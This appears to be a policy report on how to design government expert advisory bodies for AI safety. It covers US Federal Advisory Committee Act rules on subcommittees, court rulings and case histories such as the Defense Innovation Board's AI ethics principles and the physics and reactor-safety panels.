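# Expert advisory bodies for AI safety: balancing speed, expertise and transparency

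## What an expert advisory body does, and why AI makes it hard to design

An expert advisory body includes people from outside government and gives the government collective advice, but has no power to make its decisions. Governments turn to such bodies when officials cannot judge a technical question alone, such as whether a reactor design is safe or how to use a new vaccine. Governments have recently begun to seek this kind of advice on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control.

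The United States had 1,021 federal advisory committees in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024). The Department of Health and Human Services had 264 of them, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had three. The median committee had 16 members in 2020. The act, which dates from 1972, sets rules on charters, balance, open meetings and records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making* cites a government estimate that 960 committees cost about $373 million in 2019, an average of a little under $400,000.

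Many committees have a subcommittee do the technical or preparatory work and report to the full committee, called the parent committee, which adopts, changes or rejects the draft. In a two-tier structure, the subcommittee works in private and the parent committee deliberates in public. Specialists can then speak freely and read confidential material, while the public can still watch the debate before the advice becomes official. The public loses that benefit if the parent committee rubber-stamps the draft, that is, adopts it without real deliberation.

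### One piece of advice, from question to decision

Advice in a two-tier structure passes through four steps: an official asks a question, a subcommittee writes a draft, the parent committee deliberates in public, and an official decides what to do. The US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI went through these steps between July 2018 and February 2020, and the people involved left unusually full records.

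In July 2018, leaders of the US Department of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee of technologists, executives and academics, to propose ethics principles, according to the department's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019).

Eric Schmidt, the board's chairman and a former chief executive of Google, gave the job to its Science and Technology Subcommittee. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the white paper that accompanied the advice, describes the drafting process. The board held closed sessions with invited experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and public listening sessions at the last two. Members of the subcommittee then wrote the text with Heather Roff, an outside specialist who worked with the board on the project. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials "cross-examined" a draft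 to test whether the department could accept it. Breaking Defense reported that the board also ran a wargame using classified information and reviewed almost 200 pages of public comments. The list shrank from 25 draft principles to five, according to the Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. The process was therefore less orderly than the four steps suggest, because some of the officials who would receive the advice had already helped to shape it.

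The parent committee, the Defense Innovation Board, met in public at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list twelve voting members, five of them on the telephone. The board unanimously passed six sets of recommendations in a three-hour meeting. The AI principles had a half-hour slot, during which a poor connection made discussion difficult.

Members debated the draft rather than rubber-stamping it, chiefly over whether military AI needs an off switch. Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the board, warned that such systems can develop behaviour that their designers find hard to predict. VentureBeat reported that members agreed to amend the draft so that it expressly covered people disengaging a deployed system, a substantive change made in public. The public had a smaller role. Commenters got up to two minutes each, after the vote, and the meeting's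 rules barred members from answering them.

Officials took the last step on 24 February 2020, when the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* announced five principles with the same names as the board's but different wording.

| Principle | What the board advised | What the department adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People remain responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | Staff remain responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
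| Equitable | "Avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize unintended bias" |
| Governable | "Human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that misbehave | "The ability to disengage or deactivate" such systems |

In October the parent committee made the final decision on the advice, and in February officials made the final decision on what the department would do. The officials' version left out responsibility for outcomes and the explicit mention of human disengagement that members had debated in public. Some of this may be ordinary editing, and the department's text is firmer in one respect, since "will" replaced "should". The announcement included no reasons for the changes.

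Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), an advisory committee's advice is not binding, and federal officials make the final decision. Stuessy and Marchsteiner point out that the President must tell Congress how he proposes to act on a presidential committee's public report, or why he will not act, but that other advisory committees have no similar guarantee of a reply. A claim that a committee has "the final say" therefore needs clarifying, because it could refer to the wording of the advice or to the policy.

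### Speed, expertise and transparency

Three measures help in comparing one design with another.

Speed is the number of days from an official's question to usable advice. The Defense Innovation Board took between 457 and 487 days, depending on when in July 2018 the request arrived. The Defense Department then took another 116 days to decide, a delay the advisers did not cause.

Expertise is the ability to judge the technical evidence, including unpublished evidence. A group's expertise depends on the question it is asked. A distinguished computer scientist who has never seen a lab's internal test results may be less able to judge what they mean than a junior engineer who ran the tests.

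Transparency is how much outsiders can find out about who gave the advice, what interests they had, what evidence they used and what dissent there was. A body can be more open about some of these than others. The Defense Innovation Board published transcripts of its listening sessions and the names of most of the outside experts it consulted, but kept the expert sessions closed.

How much the agency or outsiders can learn about members' interests depends partly on the members' legal status. As Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain, a special government employee is a temporary official who serves for no more than 130 days in any 365, gives a personal judgment on the government's behalf, and must file a financial disclosure statement with the agency. A representative member is not a government employee and speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or a labour union. Agencies expect representative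 members to be partial and do not review them for conflicts of interest, meaning ties that could bias a member's advice. The same engineer from the same company could in principle serve in either capacity, but the agency would review her shareholdings only if she served as a special government employee.

A hypothetical case shows how speed, expertise and transparency can conflict. An official wants to know whether a company's unreleased model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids. The best evidence is the company's test logs, which it will show only to people who promise to keep them private. If a subcommittee accepts this condition, it gains expertise, but the public can't see the evidence. If it relies on published results instead, anyone can check its reasoning, but it has less evidence to work from. Even if the subcommittee accepts and finishes in a week, the parent committee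 must still announce its public meeting, ordinarily at least 15 days ahead, so the notice period lasts longer than the analysis. FACA allows shorter notice in exceptional circumstances and closed sessions for trade secrets, but each exception gives up some transparency for speed or expertise.

The Defense Innovation Board faced a conflict of this kind when it planned a closed expert session and a public listening session at Harvard for January 2019. A government shutdown had closed the office that publishes official notices, so the board could not announce the public session. It had to cancel that session but still held the closed one.

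Some changes can improve speed or transparency with little or no loss elsewhere. The subcommittee in the power-grid case could publish its members' names, employers and votes without revealing any of the test logs or delaying its work. The Federation of American Scientists complains that members must fill in a financial disclosure form before every meeting even when nothing has changed. It proposes an electronic form on which they would report only changes, which would save time without concealing anything. But even naming members can make it harder to keep experts. Several of the experts at the Defense Innovation Board's closed sessions asked it to withhold their names, and a panel that insisted on naming everyone might have lost them.

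### Why AI sharpens the problem

Advisory bodies in every technical field face some of these choices. Two features of AI make them harder, and the more obvious one is how fast the technology changes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of language model capabilities. In a 2026 data insight, it measured how long each model had ranked first. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

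Committee schedules are slow by comparison. The Defense Innovation Board met quarterly, so a typical model could take the lead and lose it between two meetings. The 15 days' notice for a public meeting is nearly a third of the median stay in the lead. Federal rules give a committee 90 days to certify the minutes of a meeting, and by then the leading model that members discussed would typically have been overtaken. The 15 months the board spent on its AI principles would have covered at least nine median stays.

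The figure has limits, some of which Epoch AI acknowledges. It counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, so some changes fall within the margin of error, and a stricter test would lengthen several of the stays at the top. The index also measures general capability, so a new leading model is not necessarily more dangerous than the old one, or dangerous in a new way. Much useful advice does not concern any particular model. A principle that people must be able to shut a system down still applies after a competitor releases a better one, although Michael McQuade, who presented the principles to the board, declined to call them "timeless". Rapid change causes the most difficulty when an official asks about one system, before a release or after an incident, and needs an answer while that system still matters.

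The other feature is that the frontier labs, the handful of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, also know the most about them. They know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests, and which failures they fixed and which they could not, all before anyone outside has used it. Outsiders often lack even basic facts. Epoch AI's table of models has estimates of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their makers keep on their own servers. The missing estimates are weak evidence, since Epoch may not have made them yet, but an outside expert who wanted the number for one of these models would have to ask the company.

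If Hillis is right that designers struggle to predict what their systems will do, a lab's staff can have the data on their own model and still misunderstand it. A government therefore has good reason to want people who did not build the model to review the evidence too. But those reviewers need access, and the people who already have it tend to work for a lab. The board's own closed sessions included OpenAI's research director and Facebook's chief AI scientist.

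The rapid pace of AI development makes this worse. An agency that wants independent advice might recruit someone who left a frontier lab a year ago. At the recent median rate, the lead would have changed about seven times since she left. Her general understanding of how labs build and test models will be much less dated than her knowledge of the current models, so she may be excellent at advising on test design but poorly placed to advise on the latest results.

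### Neighbouring institutions, and the evidence on design

Several other institutions do work similar to an advisory body's. A regulator can order a company to act and penalise it for refusing. A government testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, runs its own experiments on models and reports the results. An auditor checks one organisation's conduct or records against a stated standard. A company's own safety committee answers to that company's management or directors, and officials and the public see its work only if the company chooses to share it or is legally required to.

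Giving advice does not in itself give an advisory body any of these powers. The body cannot make an AI developer hand over a test log, so its access depends on the developer's cooperation or the legal powers of the agency it serves. It usually has no laboratory of its own either. It is useful because it brings together people from outside government and produces a joint judgment that others can examine.

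Several kinds of evidence can inform the design of such a body, each useful for a different question. Statutes and court rulings establish which arrangements are lawful in a given country, but not whether they work. Histories of older committees, such as those on nuclear reactors or epidemics, show how good or bad advice came about, although historians tend to pick the dramatic cases. Statistical studies can test, over many meetings, whether members with financial ties vote differently from their colleagues, but they have more trouble showing whether the money changed anyone's mind or companies hired people who already agreed with them. Experiments can establish cause, but usually in settings quite unlike a government committee. The record of AI panels themselves is the most directly relevant evidence, but it covers few panels and few years, and it is often too early to tell whether the advice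 was any good.

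## What the law allows: private subcommittees under public committees

US law lets a subcommittee work in private as long as it reports only to its parent committee and the parent committee deliberates on its draft. This permission comes from a federal regulation and from court rulings on the scope of FACA, which does not grant it explicitly. An earlier version of the regulation did not allow this, and the latest version dates only from December 2025, so older guides are wrong on several points, including the notice period for a public meeting.

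### The duties of a parent committee

FACA applies when Congress, the President or an agency sets up a group to get its collective advice and the group includes outsiders. The United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) contains the act's current text, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) contains the detailed rules. Together they impose six main duties.

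| Duty | In the act | In the current regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The committee may not meet or act until the agency has filed a charter giving its task, cost, likely number of meetings and duration | The charter must also describe the expertise required and state who, if anyone, may create subcommittees |
| Fair balance | Membership must be balanced in points of view and suited to the committee's work | Agencies should consider whom the advice could affect, and recruit broadly |
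| Notice | "Timely" notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | At least seven calendar days |
| Open meetings | The public may attend, and may speak or file statements subject to reasonable rules | Anyone may file a written statement, but may speak only if the agency's guidelines allow it |
| Records | The public may inspect drafts, working papers and other documents that the committee receives or produces | Agencies may not make people file a freedom of information request for them |
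| Advice only | The President or a federal officer makes every decision | A committee may have other functions only if its charter cites the authority for them |

The duty to balance a committee's membership is loose because the act sets no formula for it. The act directs congressional committees to follow this guideline when they draft laws creating advisory bodies, and tells the President and agency heads to follow it where it applies. The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees advisory committees across the government and writes the regulation. When a commenter asked for more guidance on balance during an earlier revision, the GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001) added a list of things to consider but left the choice to each agency. An agency could therefore fill most of the seats with engineers if it wanted to know how to test a model for cyber risk, but it would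 have trouble defending the same membership if it asked who should pay for the damage.

The agency also keeps a good deal of control over the committee. A designated federal officer must call or approve every meeting, attend it, and adjourn it if the officer thinks the public interest requires it. Except on presidential committees, the officer also approves the agenda. A committee expires after two years unless the President or the agency renews it or a statute sets a different term. These controls limit waste, but they also let an agency prevent a committee from meeting on an urgent question when it doesn't want the committee's advice.

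### How subcommittees became exempt

FACA's definition of an advisory committee lists committees, boards, panels and similar groups, and adds "any subcommittee or other subgroup thereof". The exemption for subcommittees depends on the words that follow, which limit the definition to groups "established or utilized to obtain advice or recommendations" for the President, an agency or an official. A subcommittee that hands its draft to a parent committee is advising that committee, and only the parent committee advises the government. On this reading, the subcommittee falls outside the definition and has no FACA duties. It does not need a charter, and it does not have to announce its meetings, admit the public or keep a public file.

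This reading is open to challenge. An agency that creates a panel of specialists under a committee usually wants the specialists' advice, and the definition does not contain the word "directly". A critic could conclude that Congress mentioned subcommittees to stop agencies from moving the real work into them. Defenders of the exemption can answer that mentioning subcommittees still has an effect on the narrower reading, because it covers any subcommittee that sends its advice straight to an official.

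The regulation in force before 2001 was closer to the challenger's view. It applied every FACA requirement except the charter to subcommittees that did not function independently of their parent committee. The General Services Administration abandoned this rule on the grounds that it went further than the statute and created a class of partly covered groups, when under the statute a group had either all the duties of an advisory committee or none. Many commenters were uneasy about how the draft rule had explained this, so the final version explained the legal reasoning more fully and added the limit on rubber-stamping discussed below. It also left agencies free to apply any FACA requirement to a subcommittee.

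The General Services Administration's *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes* described the next revision, in 2024, as the first since 2001, covering about 1,000 committees. The revision kept the exemption and was more explicit about subcommittees that bypass their parent committee. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What policies govern the use of subcommittees?* (2024), such a group no longer counted as a subcommittee, and the agency had to charter it as a new advisory committee.

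That version lasted about a year and a half. In April 2025 the General Services Administration's *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management; Planned Revision* (2025) announced another rewrite, which came out on 16 December in a package that also covered government aircraft, mail and office space. According to the agency's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025), the package took effect the same day, without public comment, because it concerned the government's own management and property. That document's one-sentence summary of the changes to advisory committees does not mention subcommittees.

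Under the new text, subcommittees remain exempt if they report only to the parent committee. But before an agency creates one that includes people from outside the parent committee, the agency head must now go through the same consultation as for a new advisory committee. He or she must explain in writing to the Committee Management Secretariat, an office in the General Services Administration, why the group is essential, what it will cost, how the agency will choose its members, and why no other source could supply the information. The agency must also send a copy to the White House budget office.

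This consultation requirement applies to the kind of subcommittee that a question about AI is most likely to need, a few specialists brought in because the parent committee lacks their knowledge. The regulation sets no deadline for the consultation, so the delay is hard to predict. The requirement does not apply if every member of the subcommittee already sits on the parent committee, or if Congress or the President required the parent committee to exist, as Congress did with the National AI Advisory Committee. It also does not require the agency to file a charter for the subcommittee or announce it in the Federal Register.

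The rewrite also dropped the sentence that expressly allowed agencies to apply FACA's rules to a subcommittee. The new text does not forbid this, so an agency can still publish its subcommittee's minutes.

Some provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations are hard to reconcile with the exemption for subcommittees. The designated federal officer must attend every subcommittee meeting from beginning to end, and each agency must keep lists of subcommittee members. The regulation also counts people who serve on a subcommittee as "committee members", and the agency head must ensure that their interests and affiliations are reviewed for conflicts. But because the regulation exempts subcommittees from its policies "in general", it is unclear whether an agency must check specialists who serve only on an exempt subcommittee for conflicts of interest. A cautious agency would check them anyway, since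 they may write the advice.

### The legal test for rubber-stamping

The 2025 rewrite kept the limit on rubber-stamping. A subcommittee must follow the rules on notice, open meetings and records if it advises an official directly, or if the parent committee will adopt its advice "without further deliberations". The Code of Federal Regulations' *What policies apply to subcommittee meetings?* (2024) has an identical sentence, and the 2001 rule had nearly the same one.

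When the General Services Administration introduced this limit, it explained that a parent committee could not "rubber-stamp" its subcommittee's recommendations, because the public would then be unable to follow the deliberations as they happened. It cautioned agencies against closing a subcommittee meeting to the public if they did not expect the parent committee to review the result. This warning appeared in the explanatory notes and an appendix to the 2001 rule. The current regulation has no appendices, so officials who read only that text will not see the reason for the limit.

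Neither version defines deliberation. The regulation sets no minimum length for the discussion and does not require the parent committee to change anything. A committee complies if it debates a draft seriously and then adopts it word for word, but may not comply if it only corrects the spelling and votes. Compliance depends largely on the discussion itself, and the best evidence of that is usually the minutes, which must describe it accurately. Other useful evidence includes how long members had the draft before the meeting, what they asked about it, and whether they considered any alternative.

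The Defense Innovation Board's half-hour public session on its AI principles would probably count as deliberation, because members argued about the off switch and amended the text. If they had instead listened to a presentation and then voted, they would have spent just as long on the draft in public, but it would be difficult to say that they had deliberated on it.

Timing makes the test harder to apply. The rule concerns drafts that the parent committee will adopt without deliberation, so the agency must decide, before the parent committee meets, whether to open the subcommittee's meetings. The agency may honestly expect a debate, only for the committee to adopt the draft without one. The agency can still publish the subcommittee's papers at that point, but it is too late to let the public attend the meetings.

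A member of the public would also struggle to enforce the test. The current regulation opens with a disclaimer, absent from the corresponding section of the 2001 rule, that it is not intended to create any right enforceable against the government. A challenger would do better to argue from the act itself, which does not mention further deliberation. The regulation may also carry less weight in court after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Judges must now decide for themselves whether FACA exempts subcommittees and whether rubber-stamping ends the exemption.

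### Notice, closed sessions and records

An agency must now announce a committee meeting at least seven calendar days ahead, down from 15 days under the 2001 rule. The act requires only "timely" notice, so this change did not need a vote in Congress. In the hypothetical power-grid case, the required notice period would now be no longer than the subcommittee's week of analysis.

The head of an agency can shorten the seven-day period in exceptional circumstances, provided the notice gives the reasons, and the President can shorten it for national security. A government that has no suitable committee needs more time, because it must complete the consultation described above, announce the new committee at least seven days before filing its charter, and file the charter before the committee meets. The Secretariat can shorten the period between announcement and filing in exceptional circumstances.

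An advisory committee can exclude the public from a meeting only on one of ten grounds, which FACA takes from the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, the law governing meetings of federal boards and commissions. The three most relevant to AI allow a committee to close a session to protect properly classified information about defence or foreign policy, to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, or to avoid a premature disclosure that would significantly frustrate a proposed agency action. A company's unpublished test logs could well count as trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and details of an unpatched flaw in a power grid's software might count as classified defence information.

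The designated officer must ask the agency head for permission to close the meeting, and the agency head must give written reasons, which anyone can request. The 2001 rule generally allowed 30 days for this review and recommended a check by the agency's lawyers, while the current rule requires only "sufficient time". The closure may cover just part of the meeting. The committee must still keep detailed minutes and publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

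The list does not include candour, so a committee cannot close a meeting just because its members would speak more freely in private. A subcommittee can still meet in private, because the open-meeting rule does not apply to it. This is probably the main legal attraction of the two-tier structure, since a committee that only wanted to protect a company's secrets could close part of its own meeting.

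Two or more members of the parent committee may meet in private, without forming a subcommittee, to gather information, carry out research or analyse facts. The 2001 rule also let them draft position papers in such meetings. The current list of exempt work does not mention drafting, and it specifies that preparatory meetings "do not include deliberation". Preparatory work is hard to distinguish from deliberation, particularly when members correspond. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, which describes the 2001 rule, notes that critics had questioned how emails fit with the exception for preparatory work. The stricter wording gives agencies another reason to use a subcommittee, whose members may deliberate, draft and email one another without relying on this exception.

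The rules on records also treat subcommittees and full committees differently. The General Services Administration relied on a 1988 Justice Department opinion concluding that the public's right to inspect documents does not extend to a subcommittee's papers if the full committee did not use them. A draft becomes a committee record once the subcommittee sends it to the full committee. An appeals court held in *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1992) that agencies must, whenever practicable, make such records available by the day of the meeting. Agencies generally cannot withhold these records as internal deliberations, but they can remove trade secrets and other protected information.

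A reporter following a two-tier body can therefore expect to see the draft that the parent committee debates, but not the versions the subcommittee rejected or the emails in which its members disagreed. Under the rule, a subcommittee that sends up less supporting material with its draft exposes less to public inspection, but it also gives the parent committee less to deliberate on.

### Other lawful ways to take advice in private

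An official can sometimes get private advice without a subcommittee. FACA covers collective advice, so she can meet several experts at once if she asks each for a separate opinion. The current regulation treats roundtables, workshops and small groups of experts the same way, as long as they do not meet regularly and make collective recommendations. This may be the fastest route, since she could call five people the same afternoon. But she would have to reconcile their answers herself, and if they began to meet every week and send her an agreed list of recommendations, they would start to look like an advisory committee without a charter.

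A group is also exempt if all its members are full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Special government employees, who are temporary, do not qualify. A team of the government's own AI testers could therefore meet in private, but it would lose this exemption if it added a professor as a temporary member.

Agencies may also consult bodies they neither created nor run. The Justice Department used to ask a committee of the American Bar Association, the main national association of lawyers, to assess candidates for federal judgeships. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the department had not "utilized" the committee in FACA's sense of the word. A lower court later reduced the test to whether an agency actually manages or controls the group. In its 2001 guidance, the General Services Administration suggested asking whether the agency determines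 the group's membership, controls its agenda or pays for its activities, although a yes to any one of these does not settle the matter.

By this test, a forum that the frontier labs set up and paid for could give officials its agreed view in private. The officials would gain quick access to people who know the models well, but they would hear an industry position that nobody was required to balance with critics' views, and the public might never learn of the meeting.

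FACA has a separate arrangement for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which are private, non-profit institutions that write reports for the government, often under contract. The agency may pay for a report but may not manage or control the committee that writes it, and the academy must certify that it has substantially complied with its own set of openness and balance rules. FACA's other requirements do not apply. The agency has less influence over membership and timing than it would with its own committee, which makes the committee more independent but is a drawback when the agency needs an answer by a particular date.

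Intelligence work has the broadest exemptions. FACA does not apply to committees of the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. The Director of National Intelligence can also exempt a committee that the director's own office sets up or uses, if the director finds that it cannot comply for national security reasons. The Commerce Department, for example, could not use that power to create a secret panel on AI chips. Congress can exempt any committee in the law that creates it.

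### What the courts have decided

The case behind the subcommittee exemption is *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983). In 1982 President Reagan set up the Private Sector Survey on Cost Control to cut government costs, led by an executive committee drawn largely from business. Task forces under the committee studied federal programmes, and a coalition of anti-hunger groups sued to make them follow FACA. According to the General Services Administration, the district court judge accepted that the task forces were "intimately involved" in gathering information and formulating possible recommendations. But he ruled that FACA covered the executive committee and not the task forces, because they had no authority to advise the President or an agency and their work was like that of staff. The appeals court affirmed the decision the same year.

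The ruling depends on how the task forces worked. It would offer little protection to a group that was called a task force but sent its reports to an agency without the parent committee reading them. The General Services Administration based its limit on rubber-stamping on that reasoning. The comparison with staff is also a little weaker when a subcommittee's members are more expert than the parent committee. Staff usually follow instructions, whereas a panel of AI specialists may be the only people involved who can tell whether the draft is right.

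Ten years later the same appeals court considered a structure whose upper tier consisted of officials. President Clinton had appointed a task force on health care reform, chaired by Hillary Clinton and including cabinet secretaries. Under it was a working group of about 300 permanent federal employees, about 40 special government employees and an unknown number of outside consultants. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a doctors' association argued that the task force had to meet in public because the First Lady was not a federal employee. The court disagreed and treated her as a government officer or employee for this purpose, so the task force was exempt as an all-federal group.

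The government had less success when it compared the working group to the task forces in the anti-hunger case. The court replied that those task forces had worked under a committee that FACA covered. In this case the upper tier was part of the government, so outsiders met the government at the level of the working group. The judges sent the case back for more evidence about whether the group had an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. The government eventually released the group's records, and the courts never settled whether FACA had applied to the group. An agency designing an AI panel therefore cannot assume that it may combine the two exemptions by placing a private group of outside experts under a committee of officials, because neither level might then deliberate in public.

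The clearest modern ruling on subcommittees is *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee* (2021). Subgroups of the Federal Aviation Administration's Drone Advisory Committee did much of the preparatory work in private, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for their records. A district court dismissed that part of the case in 2019, and the appeals court affirmed. The courts held that the subgroups were not advisory committees, despite the statute's reference to subgroups, because they advised the parent committee and not the agency. The courts dismissed the claim at an early stage, so they interpreted the statute but did not examine how the committee handled its subgroups' drafts.

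*Western Organization of Resource Councils v. Department of Energy* raised the question of rubber-stamping more directly. The plaintiffs accused a 110-member council that advises the department on coal of approving reports written by undisclosed subgroups. The allegation alone does not establish how the council worked. If such a suit gets far enough, a court can order the agency to produce drafts, emails and membership lists, which might show that the council received a finished report and approved it unchanged within minutes. Few other sources of evidence reveal as much about how a private subcommittee works.

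A judge in a FACA case decides whether a committee followed the required procedure, and the same documents would not show whether the report was any good. Members may have approved sound advice without discussing it, or got it wrong after debating for two days. Court cases are also a poor guide to how often committees rubber-stamp their subcommittees' work, because people who sue are more likely to dislike the advice than to admire it.

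A federal court has already applied FACA to a body that advised on AI. Congress created the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, also chaired the Defense Innovation Board. The commission met in private, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for access to its meetings and records. In December 2019 a district judge ruled that the commission was an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. In June 2020 the judge rejected that argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, holding that the commission was both and also had to comply with FACA.

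The decision concerned the commission as a whole and did not change the subcommittee exemption. It came from a single district court, so it does not bind other judges, and Congress could exempt the next commission in the law that creates it. The ruling did lead the commission to hold public meetings, but by then the commission had been working for more than a year. It delivered its final report in March 2021, nine months after the ruling.

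## Case histories from physics, nuclear safety, vaccines and epidemics

The histories of four older bodies are more useful than court rulings for judging whether a lawful structure produces good advice on time. Three are American: the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises on vaccines. The fourth is Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). All four separate technical work from formal advice, but they differ in what they keep private. HEPAP and ACIP come closest to the two-tier structure. ACRS opened both stages of the review described below to the public, while SAGE met in private at both levels during the Covid-19 pandemic.

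### Particle physics: a private subpanel and a public vote

The High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP) advised the US government on particle physics from 1967, according to the Department of Energy's Office of Science. For its ten-year spending plans, HEPAP relied on a subpanel, the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5), which could meet in private under the subcommittee exemption.

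Officials at the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation asked for the latest plan on 2 November 2022 and expected it the following October, according to US Particle Physics' *P5 Process*. Recruiting P5's 30 members took until the end of January. Bose (2024), who sat on the subpanel, lists four town halls at national laboratories and two online, followed by four week-long closed meetings and weekly video calls from August to December.

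HEPAP's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2023) describe how P5 worked in private. Its members had to choose among projects whose combined cost far exceeded the expected budget, and they made every decision by consensus. A member with a conflict of interest could state facts about a project but not give an opinion on it. A smaller group checked the cost and schedule of the largest projects. P5 showed its preliminary recommendations to the funding agencies in September and briefed them again in November, so the officials who would receive the advice saw it before HEPAP, P5's parent committee, debated it in public. The Defense Innovation Board had also let officials comment on a draft of its AI principles.

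HEPAP met on 7 and 8 December 2023. About 90 other people attended in person and about 930 joined online on the first day. Seidel set aside five hours and 40 minutes for discussion, and her rules allowed one vote on the whole report (*HEPAP meeting, including guidelines for the P5 presentation, discussion, and vote*, 2023). Members could ask for revisions, but P5 would decide whether to make them, outside the meeting and if necessary after the vote. HEPAP accepted the report on 8 December, according to Berkeley Lab. That was 401 days after the request.

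During the discussion, a theorist in the audience said that P5's figures for theory funding at the national laboratories did not seem to match what the laboratories had received, and P5's chairman, Hitoshi Murayama, promised to look into it. Another attendee objected that the report overstated the sign-language interpreting at the town halls. When people asked for a clearer table of what each budget would pay for, P5's deputy chairman agreed to clarify it but not to change its intent. The minutes of these sessions contain many requests for better wording and explanation, but no sign that P5 reconsidered any of its priorities.

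HEPAP's members questioned the report for hours, but the voting rule gave them little power over its contents. A member who thought P5 had ranked one telescope too high could only accept that ranking or vote against a ten-year plan for the whole field.

The conflict-of-interest rules were stricter for HEPAP's vote on the plan than for P5's drafting of it. Government lawyers barred four HEPAP members from voting because they worked at national laboratories, which the plan would help to fund. But at least six employees of such laboratories had sat on P5, which let them state facts but not opinions on matters where they had a conflict. Two HEPAP members had also sat on P5, and Seidel's guidelines did not stop them from voting on their own work. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, where most people who understand a large experiment either work on it or compete with it for money.

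According to the minutes, Murayama told a member that the parent committee's open-meeting rules may deter people from discussing sensitive issues, and that a separate panel could discuss them privately. He had just chaired a year of closed meetings, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he had no open version of P5 to compare them with.

The Department of Energy terminated the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP) on 8 August 2025 and later replaced it and five other committees with a single Office of Science Advisory Committee. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*, linked the change to President Trump's call that February for agencies to eliminate unnecessary committees not required by statute. The department's under secretary for science appoints the new committee's members and said that it would work in a "streamlined and flexible way". Its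 21 members, who include people from Nvidia and Google DeepMind, advise on all the fields that the six committees covered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026). The department scheduled the first meeting for 27 March 2026, more than seven months after HEPAP closed (*DOE Announces Meeting Date for the Office of Science Advisory Committee*).

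### Reactor safety: open meetings at both stages

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. The Atomic Energy Act requires the committee to review every application to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant and to write a report on each one, which must be public except for classified material. The NRC therefore receives the committee's advice on every new plant, even if it doesn't ask for it.

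ACRS recently reviewed a reactor that TerraPower, an American company, wants to build at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The reactor would use liquid sodium instead of water as a coolant. TerraPower applied for a construction permit on 28 March 2024. An ACRS subcommittee questioned the company and the NRC's staff on 8 and 9 October 2025, and again from 21 to 23 October. The full committee completed the review on 5 and 6 November, and its chairman signed the public letter, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025), on 16 November.

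The committee issued its letter only 39 days after the first subcommittee meeting, even though the subcommittee met in public. The agenda for that first meeting, ACRS's *US SFR Owner, LLC (TerraPower, LLC subsidiary) Construction Permit Application* (2025), describes it as open to the public, with online access.

Much of the work was already complete by October. Between June 2024 and June 2025, ACRS had published four letters on parts of the TerraPower design, including the fuel and how radioactive material might escape. The NRC's staff had been evaluating the application for more than a year. TerraPower had a strong reason to answer questions because it needed a permit, and the letter cites company documents that have both public and non-public versions. The 39 days therefore measure how fast a prepared committee can finish, and a new panel starting from the same application would have needed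 much longer.

The committee supported the permit but listed what TerraPower still had to prove before it could operate the plant. The company had yet to show how it would deal with sodium fires, which are difficult to fight, or confirm that the reactor could cool itself without power. The committee called the heat exchanger between the sodium and the plant's molten salt one of the least mature parts of the design. The committee could leave these questions open because the law requires a second review before the plant operates. A panel that advises on an AI model only once, just before release, would have to resolve such doubts before release or accept them.

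NRC's *ACRS 2025 Letter Reports* (2025) lists the committee's letters by date, with a column for responses. This is a simple way to show whether officials answered the advice, although in this case the committee said it did not want a formal response.

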